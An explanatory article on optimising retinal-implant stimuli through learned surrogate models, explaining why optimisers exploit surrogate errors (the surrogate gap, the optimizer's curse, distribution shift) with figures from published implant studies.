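# Optimising stimuli against a learned surrogate model: why adversarial inputs fool the surrogate but not the true system

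## What does it mean to optimise a stimulus through a learned model?

Optimising a stimulus through a learned model means using the model to find an input that makes a system respond as desired. An engineer records how the system responds to many inputs, fits a neural network to those recordings, and then searches for good inputs using the network in place of the system. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Designers of retinal implants, lenses and scientific instruments use the method, usually because the real system is slow or awkward to experiment on. A known failure of the method is that the search can settle on an input for which the network predicts an excellent response but the real system responds badly.

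### The inverse problem

The leading example is the retinal implant, a grid of electrodes in a blind person's eye. Current through the electrodes makes the person see spots of light called phosphenes. Let *s* be the stimulus, meaning the settings of all the electrodes, and let *f* be the true system that receives the stimulus, here the person's retina and brain. Then *f*(*s*) is the response, here what the person sees. A model that predicts the response to a given stimulus is called a forward model.

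An implant has to solve the problem in the other direction. A camera supplies a target image *t*, and the implant's software must find the stimulus that makes the person see it. Granley, Relic and Beyeler (2022), in *Hybrid Neural Autoencoders for Stimulus Encoding in Visual and Other Sensory Neuroprostheses*, write this inverse problem as a minimisation:

*s*\* = the stimulus *s* that minimises *d*(*f*(*s*), *t*)

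Here *d* measures the distance between two responses, for instance the average difference in brightness across all pixels. The loss of a stimulus *s* is *d*(*f*(*s*), *t*). The goal is the closest achievable response because, for many target images, no stimulus produces an exact match.

The simplest encoding treats each electrode as a pixel and sets its current according to the brightness of the matching patch of the image. Granley and colleagues explain that this often gives unrecognisable results. Phosphenes tend to appear as lines, wedges and blobs, and they differ from patient to patient. Two electrodes that activate the same bundle of nerve fibres also may not produce two separate spots.

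### Searching by slope

The simulated implant in that study has 225 electrodes with three settings each (pulse strength, frequency and duration), so one stimulus is a list of 675 numbers, and there are far too many possible stimuli to try them all. The gradient makes a search of this size practical. It is a list of 675 slopes, one for each setting, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that setting increases. Gradient descent moves every setting a small step against its slope, recomputes the slopes at the new point, and repeats.

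For a neural network, backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass forwards and one pass backwards, however many inputs there are. The network is a chain of simple operations, each with a slope that the computer can calculate, and backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to multiply these slopes together from the loss back to the input. Training a network on examples uses the same calculation, applied to the weights.

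The true system seldom allows any of this. We have no formula for a living person's response, so there is nothing to differentiate. An experimenter could nudge each setting in turn and see what changes, but with 675 settings that takes 676 stimulations for a single step, and a search may need thousands of steps. Simulators can pose a milder form of the same problem. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) deals with Finesse, a simulator that is not differentiable, so designers have to estimate slopes by nudging the settings, which takes more computation for larger detectors.

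Speed alone can be a weaker reason to use a surrogate. In the lens-design experiment in *Inductively Scalable, Single-Step Neural Surrogates for Wave-Scattering Inverse Problems* (2026), optimising a lens took 372 seconds through a neural network and 479 seconds through a differentiable physics solver.

### The pipeline

The usual way round the obstacle is a surrogate, written *f̂*: a neural network fitted to input-output pairs from *f*, so that gradients can pass through it. The idea is decades old. Jordan and Jacobs, in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, used it to train a network to balance a pole on a moving cart. Brody, in *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models*, set out the calculation as a product of three factors. With *w* for the weights of the network that produces the stimulus, *r* for the response and *E* for the error, it reads:

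∂*E*/∂*w* = ∂*s*/∂*w* × ∂*r*/∂*s* × ∂*E*/∂*r*

The engineer built the network and chose the error measure, so the first and third factors are known. The second factor, the effect of the stimulus on the response, is a property of the true system. The surrogate provides an estimate of it, and every step of the search depends on that estimate. Brody already recognised the danger that a model's prediction can be exactly right at a point where its slope is wrong.

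*Deep Learning-Based Perceptual Stimulus Encoder for Bionic Vision* (Relic, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) applied the modern version of the pipeline to a 60-electrode retinal implant.

1. Sample stimuli. They drew 50,000 at random, each with between 1 and 30 electrodes switched on at 1 to 10 microamps.
2. Record the responses. They passed every stimulus through a phosphene model, a simulator that predicts what an implant user sees.
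3. Fit the surrogate. They trained a small network on 80 per cent of the pairs to produce the same images as the simulator, and kept the other 20 per cent for testing. The average error on such unused pairs is the held-out error.
4. Freeze the surrogate. From here on its weights stay fixed. Otherwise training could lower the loss by changing the predictions instead of improving the stimuli.
5. Train an encoder through it. The encoder is a second network, which takes a target image and outputs a stimulus. The surrogate predicts the resulting percept, the computer measures how far this lies from the target, and backpropagation carries the error back through the frozen surrogate to the encoder's weights. This is end-to-end training.
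6. Deploy the encoder on the true system. The surrogate has done its work and drops out.

Step 3 minimises the average of *d*(*f̂*(*s*), *f*(*s*)) over the sampled stimuli, and step 5 minimises the average of *d*(*f̂*(*g*(*t*)), *t*) over the targets, where *g* is the encoder. The true system *f* appears only in the first expression, and only at stimuli drawn at random before the encoder existed. Step 5 therefore never checks the encoder's stimuli against *f*.

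A network can also be trained on the same recordings to predict the stimulus directly from the response, without a surrogate. Relic and colleagues tried this for three simulated patients and got a larger reconstruction error each time than with a surrogate (0.0371 against 0.0317, 0.0718 against 0.0547, and 0.0456 against 0.0311). They point out that several different stimuli may produce the same percept. A network that learns from all of them tends towards their average, which can be a bad stimulus even if each of them is good. Training through a surrogate avoids this problem because any stimulus that yields the right response will do.

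An optimiser can also work without the encoder, by holding the surrogate and the target fixed and adjusting a single stimulus directly. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) describes this form of the method for optical devices, where the "stimulus" is the device's geometry. The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes experiments that use the same method. Researchers fit a network to an animal's recorded neural activity, synthesise an image that maximises the predicted response of chosen neurons, and then show the animal the image to test the prediction.

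The choice between direct search and a trained encoder depends mostly on time. A designer needs a lens once and can wait six minutes for it. An implant needs a new stimulus for every camera frame, so it is better to do the searching in advance and store the result in an encoder, which took 1.2 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor in the study by Granley and colleagues. The drawback is that all targets share one set of weights. If training adjusts those weights to exploit an error in the surrogate, the stimuli for many targets can go wrong together, whereas a bad direct search affects only one.

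### Two approximations in a row

The recordings in step 2 above came from a simulator rather than a patient, which is common. *Optimizing Retinal Prosthetic Stimuli with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2024) describes the patient's visual pathway, a computational model that simulates the pathway, and a neural network that copies the computational model. The computational model is a reference model, a trusted simulator or metric that stands in for the true system during an experiment. The "virtual patient" for implants in the visual cortex in Fine and Boynton's *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* (2024) could also serve as a reference model. The literature's vocabulary can mislead, as when Granley and colleagues call their simulator the "true forward model" and write it as *f*, although it only approximates a person.

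A stimulus can therefore fail because the surrogate differs from the reference model, because the reference model differs from the patient, or both. Most experiments measure only the first difference. Relic and colleagues left tests on implant users to future work, and Granley and colleagues used only simulated patients. Simulation is a reasonable choice because it gives exact, repeatable results and puts no patient at risk. But the failures these studies report are disagreements between two computer programs, and tests on patients could reveal more.

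Evidence on the second departure is more limited. *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants* (Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) examined one part of it, how users judge what they see. Earlier studies had tuned encoders to a patient's preferences with a simulated user, who tended to pick whichever of two images had the lower computed error. Schoinas and colleagues replaced the simulated user with 17 sighted students, who viewed simulated phosphenes on a monitor. The students made the same choice as the simulated user in only about half the trials, as expected by chance. The tuning still helped, with 16 of the 17 students favouring the personalised stimuli in the main experiment. Because the phosphenes came from a simulator, the experiment did not test how well that simulator matches a blind person's vision.

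A few groups have measured the living system. In *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex*, Granley, Moure, Grani and colleagues tested stimuli on a person instead of a reference model. According to UCSB's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant*, he was a 27-year-old blind man with a 96-channel array in his visual cortex that could both stimulate and record. They trained a forward model on his cortical responses, searched it for stimuli, and delivered those stimuli to him. The stimuli produced the intended patterns of brain activity more accurately than conventional methods did, and with less current. The team used both kinds of optimiser, a learned inverse network for real-time use and a gradient search on single stimuli for precision.

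### Adversarial examples, with and without an adversary

A stimulus that works on the surrogate but fails on the true system resembles the adversarial examples that machine-learning researchers have studied since 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely visible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines them as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. For instance, an altered picture of a panda still looks like a panda to people, but the network gives it another label.

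The usual setting involves an attacker. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies adversarial examples as "evasion attacks", in which somebody alters the input to a working classifier to change its output. One team made a classifier fail to recognise road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

The engineer who trains a stimulus encoder wants to improve the true response, but the encoder is trained only to lower the loss predicted by the surrogate. The predicted loss can fall because the true response has improved, or because the surrogate predicts a better response to the new stimulus than the true system gives. The optimiser cannot distinguish these cases. Lowering the predicted loss in the second way is called exploitation. It happens without an attacker, because the way optimisers search exposes the surrogate's errors as a by-product of the task.

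The two settings also differ in how much the input can vary. An attacker typically starts with a natural image and keeps the change small so that people won't notice it. An encoder has no original to stay close to and can output any stimulus within the device's limits, including ones unlike anything in the surrogate's training data. Granley and colleagues accordingly describe the stimuli in their study as "almost adversarial". Here, an adversarial stimulus is any stimulus found by optimisation for which the surrogate's prediction differs greatly from the true system's response, whether or not anybody intended the mismatch.

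### The surrogate gap

The size of the disagreement has a simple measure. The surrogate gap of a stimulus is the loss it earns on the true system (or on the reference model, where that is all an experiment has) minus the loss that the surrogate predicts for it:

gap(*s*) = *d*(*f*(*s*), *t*) − *d*(*f̂*(*s*), *t*)

Take two stimuli for the same target, with invented numbers:

- Stimulus A: predicted loss 0.10, true loss 0.12, gap 0.02.
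- Stimulus B: predicted loss 0.03, true loss 0.60, gap 0.57.

An optimiser that works from predicted loss alone will choose B, although A is five times better on the true system.

The gap differs from the held-out error, which averages the difference between predicted and true responses over many stimuli. If *d* obeys the triangle inequality, as the average absolute difference between pixels does, the gap is at most *d*(*f*(*s*), *f̂*(*s*)), the surrogate's prediction error at *s*. So the surrogate in the example must be wrong about B by at least 0.57. Its held-out error could still be 0.01, because that average covers stimuli drawn the same way as the training data, and B may be unlike any of them.

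## What happened when a retinal-implant encoder was trained through a surrogate?

Granley and colleagues measured the failure in simulated retinal implants. They fitted a surrogate that copied their phosphene model almost perfectly on held-out stimuli, trained an encoder through it, and then ran the encoder's stimuli on the phosphene model itself. A digit classifier correctly identified only 18 to 54 per cent of the resulting images, depending on the simulated patient. When the team trained an encoder directly on the phosphene model, the classifier identified 89 to 98 per cent.

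### Why phosphenes streak

The implants in these studies are epiretinal, meaning they lie on the inner surface of the retina, against the ganglion cells. Each ganglion cell sends a long fibre, its axon, across that surface to the optic nerve, so an electrode also sits above axons from cells some distance away. A pulse excites these axons too, and the person sees light in the part of the visual field that the distant cells serve. Because the axons of many cells run in one bundle, the perceived light, called a phosphene, is often a streak that follows the bundle.

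Beyeler, Nanduri and colleagues (*A model of ganglion axon pathways accounts for percepts*, 2019) asked four blind implant users to draw what they saw when a single electrode was active. Few of the drawings showed round spots, and one user drew only thin lines. The team then fitted a model with two parameters per person. The first, ρ, sets how quickly the effect of a pulse fades with distance across the fibres, which controls the size of the phosphene. The second, λ, sets how quickly it fades with distance along the fibres, which controls the elongation. The fitted values ranged from 144 to 437 micrometres for ρ and from 500 to 1,420 micrometres for λ.

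This "axon map" predicted the drawings better than the older scoreboard model, in which every electrode produces a round blob, but it is still an approximation. Fibre direction explained 39 to 57 per cent of the variation in phosphene orientation for three of the users, and only 2 per cent for the fourth.

*Cross-Modal Guidance for Out-of-View Object Search in Simulated Prosthetic Vision* (2026) gives the model in one line. The brightness at a point of the visual field is

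*b* = max over *p* of Σₑ *a*ₑ exp(−*d*ₑ² / 2ρ² − *d*ₛ² / 2λ²)

Here *p* runs over the points of the axon that belongs to that part of the visual field, *a*ₑ is the strength of the current at electrode *e*, *d*ₑ is the distance from *p* to the electrode, and *d*ₛ is the distance from *p* to the cell body. The sum adds the contributions of all the electrodes at one point of the axon, and the maximum keeps only the value at the most strongly stimulated point. The maximum makes the model nonlinear, so the picture from two electrodes together may not equal the sum of their separate pictures.

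Granley and colleagues used an extended version in which pulse settings also matter. A higher amplitude makes a phosphene larger and brighter, a higher frequency makes it brighter but not larger, and pulse duration changes the length of the streak.

### An encoder scored by its own surrogate

The earlier study by Relic and colleagues used the simpler axon map, and its 60-electrode encoder chose only amplitudes. The surrogate was a single-layer network, fitted separately for each simulated patient. The encoder learned to build the strokes of handwritten digits out of streaks. It did badly on strokes that ran across the fibres and on thick digits, for which it switched on many electrodes and produced large blobs.

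These results are all surrogate predictions. Relic and colleagues define reconstruction error as the squared difference between the target and the surrogate's image, and they do not report running the encoder's stimuli through the phosphene model. The surrogate gap in their study is therefore unknown. Errors of 0.0311 to 0.0547 could come from a good encoder or from one that exploited flaws in the surrogate. The encoder's advantage over the network that learned the inverse directly is uncertain for the same reason. If the surrogate was used to score both networks, the comparison may have favoured the encoder, because only the encoder was trained against the surrogate.

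### The same method on a larger implant

Granley, Relic and Beyeler repeated the method with 225 electrodes spaced 400 micrometres apart in a square grid, and this time they ran the stimuli on the phosphene model. They simulated four patients, one for each combination of a small or large ρ (150 or 800 micrometres) and a small or large λ (100 or 1,500).

The surrogate took an amplitude and a frequency for each electrode as input. For each training stimulus, the team picked between 1 and 30 electrodes at random and gave each one an amplitude of 1 to 10 times the threshold current and a frequency of 1 to 200 hertz. They also picked 10 to 100 "noise" electrodes, which received an amplitude or a frequency but not both, to teach the surrogate that a visible phosphene needs both. They generated 50,000 stimuli for each patient and, as in the earlier study, kept a fifth of them for testing.

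On the 10,000 held-out stimuli, the surrogate's mean absolute error (the average difference in brightness per pixel) was between 0.0078 and 0.0189. Its images looked nearly identical to those of the phosphene model, and by the usual standards of machine learning it needed no further work.

For comparison, the team also removed the need for a surrogate. The original phosphene model was slow and not differentiable, so they rewrote its equations as matrix operations that a graphics processor can run in parallel, and replaced the curved path along each axon with 500 short segments. The new version was differentiable and up to 5,000 times faster. An encoder trained on this version has no surrogate to exploit, because the same model is used to compute its gradients and to score it.

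The third contestant was the simple pixel-by-pixel encoding, which the team calls "naive". It leaves frequency and pulse duration constant.

### Results on the phosphene model

The team ran all three encoders' stimuli for the test digits through the phosphene model and scored the resulting images in three ways. Recognisability is a digit classifier's accuracy on these images, as a percentage of its accuracy on the original digits. The joint loss is the mean absolute error plus a term that compares the features a network trained on photographs extracts from the images.

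| Patient (ρ, λ) | Encoder | Recognisability (%) | Mean absolute error | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 100 | Naive | 90.3 | 0.1855 | 1.161 |
| | Through surrogate | 53.8 | 0.1351 | 2.509 |
| | Direct | 98.1 | 0.064 | 0.559 |
| 150, 1500 | Naive | 78.1 | 0.214 | 1.442 |
| | Through surrogate | 30.7 | 0.2431 | 3.118 |
| | Direct | 89.3 | 0.1412 | 1.029 |
| 800, 100 | Naive | 34.8 | 1.500 | 8.152 |
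| | Through surrogate | 19.9 | 0.2135 | 1.692 |
| | Direct | 95.9 | 0.113 | 0.913 |
| 800, 1500 | Naive | 28.8 | 1.726 | 8.780 |
| | Through surrogate | 18.1 | 0.2237 | 1.694 |
| | Direct | 94.8 | 0.126 | 0.957 |

For all four patients, the surrogate-trained encoder produced digits that were less recognisable than those from the naive rule, which involves no learning. Guessing among ten digits would score about 10 per cent, so the results for the patients with large phosphenes are not far above chance.

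The surrogate-trained encoder did better in the other two columns, with a lower mean absolute error than the naive rule for three patients and a lower joint loss for the two with ρ = 800. For those two, however, the naive rule was easy to beat. Large phosphenes overlap and their brightness adds up, so a rule that ignores the overlap makes the whole image far too bright, and an error of 1.5 per pixel mostly reflects that excess brightness. Konermann, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Stimulus Encoding for Retinal Implants via Sparse Projected Gradient Descent*, tested simple downsampling on the same four patients but let it rescale the brightness. For ρ = 800, downsampling had a mean absolute error on digits of 0.217 and 0.220, about the same as the surrogate-trained encoder's 0.2135 and 0.2237. Their implant had 784 electrodes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much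 of the encoder's apparent advantage came from turning the brightness down.

### Held-out error and final error

For the patient with ρ = 800 and λ = 100, the surrogate's held-out error was 0.0078 and the encoder's final error was 0.2135, about 27 times as high. This ratio overstates the surrogate's contribution to the final error, because held-out error compares the surrogate with the phosphene model, whereas final error compares the phosphene model's image with the target digit. Even a perfect surrogate would leave some final error, because the phosphene model can't reproduce many of the digits exactly.

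We can estimate that unavoidable part from the error of the directly trained encoder. For this patient it was 0.113, so training through the surrogate added 0.1005. The true unavoidable error may be somewhat lower, because the direct encoder was a single network for the whole range of simulated patients, whereas the surrogate method had a network for each.

Suppose the surrogate were as accurate everywhere as on its held-out stimuli, with an error in predicted loss of at most ε. The true loss of the surrogate-trained encoder's stimuli would then be at most ε above their predicted loss. If training succeeded, that predicted loss would be no higher than the predicted loss of the direct encoder's stimuli, which would be at most ε above their true loss. The extra loss from training through the surrogate therefore could not exceed 2ε.

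| Patient (ρ, λ) | Held-out error (ε) | Limit (2ε) | Actual extra error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, 100 | 0.0119 | 0.0238 | 0.0711 |
| 150, 1500 | 0.0189 | 0.0378 | 0.1019 |
| 800, 100 | 0.0078 | 0.0156 | 0.1005 |
| 800, 1500 | 0.0115 | 0.0230 | 0.0977 |

The actual cost was about three to six times the limit. This check is rough because the encoders minimised the joint loss rather than the mean absolute error alone, and the direct encoder could also set the pulse duration. But the result is consistent with the surrogate being much less accurate on the encoder's stimuli than on random ones. The held-out error also did not predict which patients would fare worst, since the two surrogates with the lowest held-out errors produced the two least recognisable sets of digits.

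### Where the surrogate went wrong

For the two patients with ρ = 800, Granley and colleagues show examples in which the surrogate predicts a readable digit but the phosphene model turns the same stimulus into something drastically different. They found that the two models disagreed most at extreme settings, such as a very high frequency with a low amplitude. The encoder converged to these settings, where the loss has a minimum under the surrogate but not under the phosphene model.

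The surrogate's predictions were worst at low amplitudes and high frequencies, which are also the settings that produce sharp images when a patient's phosphenes are large. Low amplitudes keep the phosphenes small, and frequency can be used to control brightness. The directly trained encoder used this strategy for large ρ, and training through the surrogate also pushes an encoder towards it. There was also a distribution shift, because no electrode in the training stimuli combined a working frequency with an amplitude between zero and the threshold, although the encoder could output such values.

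The direct encoder's strategy has its own weakness, because it relies on the phosphene model being right that frequency does not affect phosphene size. *Axonal stimulation affects the linear summation of single-point perception* reports data from three users of the Argus II implant in which higher frequencies tended to make phosphenes slightly larger. One participant may account for most of the effect. If the effect is real, the direct encoder has tuned its stimuli to an error in the reference model, and no test on that model could reveal the error.

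Errors in a reference model may still do less harm than errors in a surrogate. In a separate experiment, Granley and colleagues gave the direct encoder incorrect, randomly drawn values of ρ and λ, so it designed stimuli for the wrong patient. Its joint loss averaged 1.35, compared with 0.92 with the correct values and 3.13 for the naive rule. The surrogate-trained encoder's loss was above 1.35 in all four cases, even though its surrogate was made for the right patient. The two experiments cover different sets of patients, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the kind of error matters as well as its size. A wrong ρ makes the model's errors smooth and regular, and a stimulus designed for slightly larger phosphenes still produces roughly the right shape.

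### Was the larger search space to blame?

Granley and colleagues suspected that their surrogate did worse than the one in the earlier study because the space of stimuli was larger. Their encoder had to choose 225 amplitudes and 225 frequencies, compared with 60 amplitudes in the earlier study, but both surrogates were trained on 50,000 stimuli. A larger space leaves bigger gaps between the training stimuli, where the surrogate can be wrong.

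The explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weak. Relic and colleagues scored their encoder with the surrogate, while the later study scored its encoder with the phosphene model, so the earlier encoder may have failed in the same way without anyone noticing. The later study also used a more complicated phosphene model. Neither study ran a fair test, which would hold the phosphene model fixed, vary the number of settings the encoder controls, and measure the gap each time.

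The team could not recommend training through a surrogate unless the forward model was simple or had few inputs. They called the problem open and said adversarial training might reduce it.

### How fair was the comparison?

The surrogate-trained encoder was at a disadvantage against the direct encoder because it could not set pulse duration. Granley and colleagues left that setting out because the surrogate performed poorly with it, so the surrogate-trained encoder chose 450 numbers and the direct encoder 675. Pulse duration was useful to the direct encoder, which used short pulses to draw lines along the fibres and long pulses to draw lines across them. Some of the difference between the two encoders must come from this missing setting.

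The naive rule does not vary pulse duration or frequency, so the surrogate-trained encoder's missing pulse-duration setting does not explain why it performed worse. The encoder could in principle have copied the naive stimuli, but for the two patients with ρ = 150 it chose stimuli with more than twice the joint loss, which training was supposed to reduce. Either training failed, or the surrogate predicted a low loss for stimuli whose actual loss was high. Granley and colleagues report that the encoder appeared to perform well on the surrogate, which suggests that it exploited the surrogate's errors.

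However, that report is based on examples. The study does not give the average loss that the surrogate predicted for the encoder's stimuli, so readers cannot calculate the surrogate gap. The team writes that adversarial stimuli arose "often" but gives no count. They tested the surrogate only on handwritten digits and dropped it from their experiment with photographs because it had done so badly.

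Three of the four simulated patients are also unlike any user Beyeler and colleagues measured. The fourth, with ρ = 150 and λ = 1,500, closely resembles the user with fitted values of 144 and 1,414. For this simulated patient, recognisability fell from 78 per cent with the naive rule to 31 per cent with the surrogate-trained encoder.

### What later implant studies did

Wu, Karetić and colleagues (2023) continued the surrogate approach in *A Deep Learning-based in silico Framework for Optimization on Retinal Prosthetic Stimulation*. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that turns one image into another, to copy the axon map, then trained an encoder through it. With 60 electrodes, a classifier scored 97 per cent on the digits produced with the encoder, compared with 61 per cent for plain downsampling.

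The two figures come from different models. The simulator produced the images for downsampling, and the surrogate produced those for the encoder. The paper doesn't report testing the encoder's stimuli on the simulator, so the improvement could be real, could come from the encoder exploiting the surrogate's errors, or could be a mix of both.

Other details in the paper give reason for doubt. The team fitted the surrogate using images of digits as stimuli, but in the version with 784 electrodes, the encoder's stimuli had almost no structural similarity to those images (between −0.07 and 0.03, where 1 means identical). Wu and colleagues noticed that the stimuli looked more like the output of an edge filter, and suggested that the encoder had learned to imitate the processing of retinal ganglion cells. The encoder may also have moved to stimuli on which nobody had tested the surrogate. The team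 also observed that the encoder with the highest classification scores did not produce the best-looking images.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Optimizing Retinal Prosthetic Stimuli with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks*, did measure its results with the simulator. The team trained a network that runs in both directions, from stimulus to percept and back, on 10 million random pairs for an implant with 81 electrodes. The classifier recognised 59 per cent of the digits with either this network or a simple linear map, against 29 per cent with downsampling. Gains measured with the simulator can thus look modest for a harder patient. The simulated patient had much longer streaks than the one in the 2023 study (λ = 1,550 instead of 500), so the drop from that study's 97 per cent does not show that the earlier encoder exploited its surrogate.

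Several groups avoided the neural surrogate. *Visual Fixation-Based Retinal Prosthetic Simulation* (2024) used the axon map itself to compute the percepts. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* describes a simulator for implants in the visual cortex that was designed to be differentiable. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses* (2023) kept an explicit phosphene model and tuned the encoder using patient feedback. *Smart Navigation for Visual Prostheses in Virtual Reality* (2026) trained its encoder through the scoreboard model, which is simple enough to need no surrogate. Using the scoreboard model avoids the surrogate's errors but again assumes round phosphenes, which most epiretinal users do not see.

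Among these later studies, only Konermann and colleagues directly measured a gap between the surrogate and the axon map. They built a linear surrogate by recording the image each electrode produced alone and treating the image from any stimulus as a weighted sum of those images. Using small pictures of clothing, they searched for stimuli on the linear model and scored them on both models. For three of the four patients, the mean absolute error was at most 0.01 higher on the axon map. For the patient with ρ = 150 and λ = 1,500, it doubled from 0.08 on the linear model to 0.16 on the axon map.

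Little of that increase looks like exploitation. Plain downsampling, which involves no search, also got worse for this patient, from 0.17 to 0.24. The linear model underestimated the error of stimuli in general, and the optimised stimuli still did better than the downsampled ones on the axon map. A surrogate with a large gap can therefore still be useful if it ranks stimuli in roughly the right order. The method also kept every amplitude within the range the device can deliver. An older method without that restriction used negative currents to reach an error of 0.00 on the linear model. After the team converted those stimuli into deliverable ones, the error on the axon map was 4.34.

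Haji Ghaffari, Akwaboah and colleagues (2022) had already tested a surrogate's proposals on living tissue. In *Real-Time Optimization of Retinal Ganglion Cell Spatial Activity*, they looked for pulses that would excite a small, round patch of cells in isolated mouse retinas. They fitted small networks to the measured responses, searched them for the best pulse, delivered it, and recorded the cells' response. Early proposals were sometimes badly wrong. In one region, a network fitted to five measurements led to a pulse that produced no meaningful activity, which the team saw at once and corrected for by collecting more data. Within 20 measurements they had found the best achievable type of response in all 24 regions. They confirmed this by trying every pulse, which was possible because the search covered only 46 combinations of two settings, amplitude and pulse shape.

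## Why does an optimiser find the surrogate's errors?

Three mechanisms push an optimiser towards the surrogate's errors. Choosing the candidate with the best predicted score favours those that the surrogate's errors make look better than they are. Optimising the predicted score can also produce stimuli unlike any in the training data, where the errors are larger. Finally, a surrogate with accurate predictions can still have the wrong gradients, so gradient descent moves in the wrong direction.

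Much of the research uses scores, where higher is better, instead of losses. The arguments are the same with the signs reversed.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose ten stimuli all have a true score of 0, and the surrogate's predictions for them have independent random errors that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The ten are equally good, so it does not matter which one the optimiser picks. But the highest of the ten predictions is about 1.54 on average, so the winner falls short of its prediction by about one and a half standard deviations. The shortfall grows with the number of candidates:

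| Candidates | Average shortfall of the winner (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name and showed that it is general. The true scores need not be equal and the errors need not be normal or independent. The theorem assumes only that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each candidate's estimate equals its true score on average. The proof, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out, takes two steps. Let *v* stand for true scores and *v̂* for estimates, let *c* be the candidate with the highest estimate, and let *b* be the candidate that is truly best. Then

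*v̂*(*c*) − *v*(*c*) ≥ *v̂*(*c*) − *v*(*b*) ≥ *v̂*(*b*) − *v*(*b*)

The left inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true score than *b*, and the right one because no candidate has a higher estimate than *c*. The last expression is the error for one fixed candidate, and this error averages zero when the estimates are unbiased. The average overestimate for the chosen candidate is therefore at least zero.

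The curse is strongest when candidates are nearly tied. With three candidates whose true scores are equal, the average shortfall is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 when the scores are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. (The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case, and Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) raised it.) This suggests that the problem gets worse late in a search, when the remaining candidates are about equally good and the errors determine which one is chosen.

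Correlated errors weaken the effect. If the surrogate overrates every candidate by the same amount, its errors don't change which one the optimiser picks. Neighbouring stimuli tend to share errors because a neural network's output usually changes gradually with its input, so a thousand small variations on one stimulus produce a much smaller shortfall than the table gives for a thousand independent candidates. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that the average overestimate cannot exceed 2σ√(ln *N*) for *N* candidates if the errors average zero and large ones are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

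Selection often still finds a better candidate, but not one as good as predicted. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for candidates whose true scores vary. The winner's true lead over the average candidate is *h*² times its estimated lead, where *h*² is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between candidates. With ten candidates and *h*² = 0.5, a winner that seems 1.54 standard deviations above average is really 0.77 above. The true lead keeps growing as the number of candidates increases.

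Selection can make things worse when the starting point is already good and most changes are harmful. The same paper considers a change that truly lowers the score by *e*, judged by a measurement with a standard deviation of *e*. The measurement wrongly shows an improvement about 16 per cent of the time. In those cases, an optimiser that adopts every apparent improvement would adopt the change, and the measurement would overstate its value by 1.53*e* on average.

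### Leaving the training data

The optimizer's curse can occur even if the surrogate's only flaw is random error. But a trained network's errors are fixed once training ends, rather than drawn at random for each stimulus, and they depend on how closely the stimulus resembles the training data. As the optimiser moves away from that data, the assumption that the surrogate's estimates are unbiased no longer holds.

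Let a stimulus be a single number *s*, and let its true score be *f*(*s*) = *s* − *s*²/4. This score peaks at 1 when *s* = 2. An engineer has data only for *s* between 0 and 1, where the curve is almost straight, and fits a line by least squares: *f̂*(*s*) = 0.75*s* + 0.042. On that range the line is never wrong by more than 0.042. An optimiser that starts at 0.5 and follows the line upwards produces this sequence:

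| *s* | Predicted score | True score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2.29 | 0.75 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 3.04 | 0.00 | 3.04 |

The true score rises with the prediction until *s* = 2, which is beyond the range of the data, and then falls while the prediction keeps rising. At *s* = 4 the surrogate predicts 3.04, but the true score is 0, which is lower than where the search began. More data from the same range would not help, because the surrogate is already the best straight-line fit there.

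Held-out error does not reveal this. Let *p*(*s*) be how often a stimulus occurs in the training data and *q*(*s*) how often the optimiser produces it. The average error on the optimiser's stimuli is the held-out average with each error multiplied by *q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*). If the optimiser produces some kind of stimulus a thousand times as often as it occurs in the data, errors on that kind count a thousand times as much. If the data contain no stimuli of that kind, held-out error carries no information about the surrogate's errors on them.

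The region where the surrogate is wrong can also lie inside the range of the data, as long as it is small. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which the true score rises steadily to a maximum and then drops to zero over the last sliver of the range. A straight line through the origin fits this well. If the sliver is 1 per cent of the range and the maximum is 1, the line's mean squared error is about 0.003. But the line is highest at the end of the range, where it predicts 0.995 and the true score is 0.

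In this example the data are unlimited, noise-free and evenly spread, so the error isn't due to chance. A second line fitted to fresh data would be identical, so comparing the two couldn't reveal the error. The usual statistical remedy for the optimizer's curse, choosing an option with one half of the data and evaluating it with the other, therefore doesn't help here.

A test set can easily miss a small region where the surrogate is wrong. Suppose one random stimulus in 100,000 falls in such a region, and the surrogate's error there is 0.5. A test set of 10,000 stimuli, the size used in the implant study, has a 90 per cent chance of containing no stimuli from that region. Even with unlimited testing, the region would add only 0.000005 to the average error.

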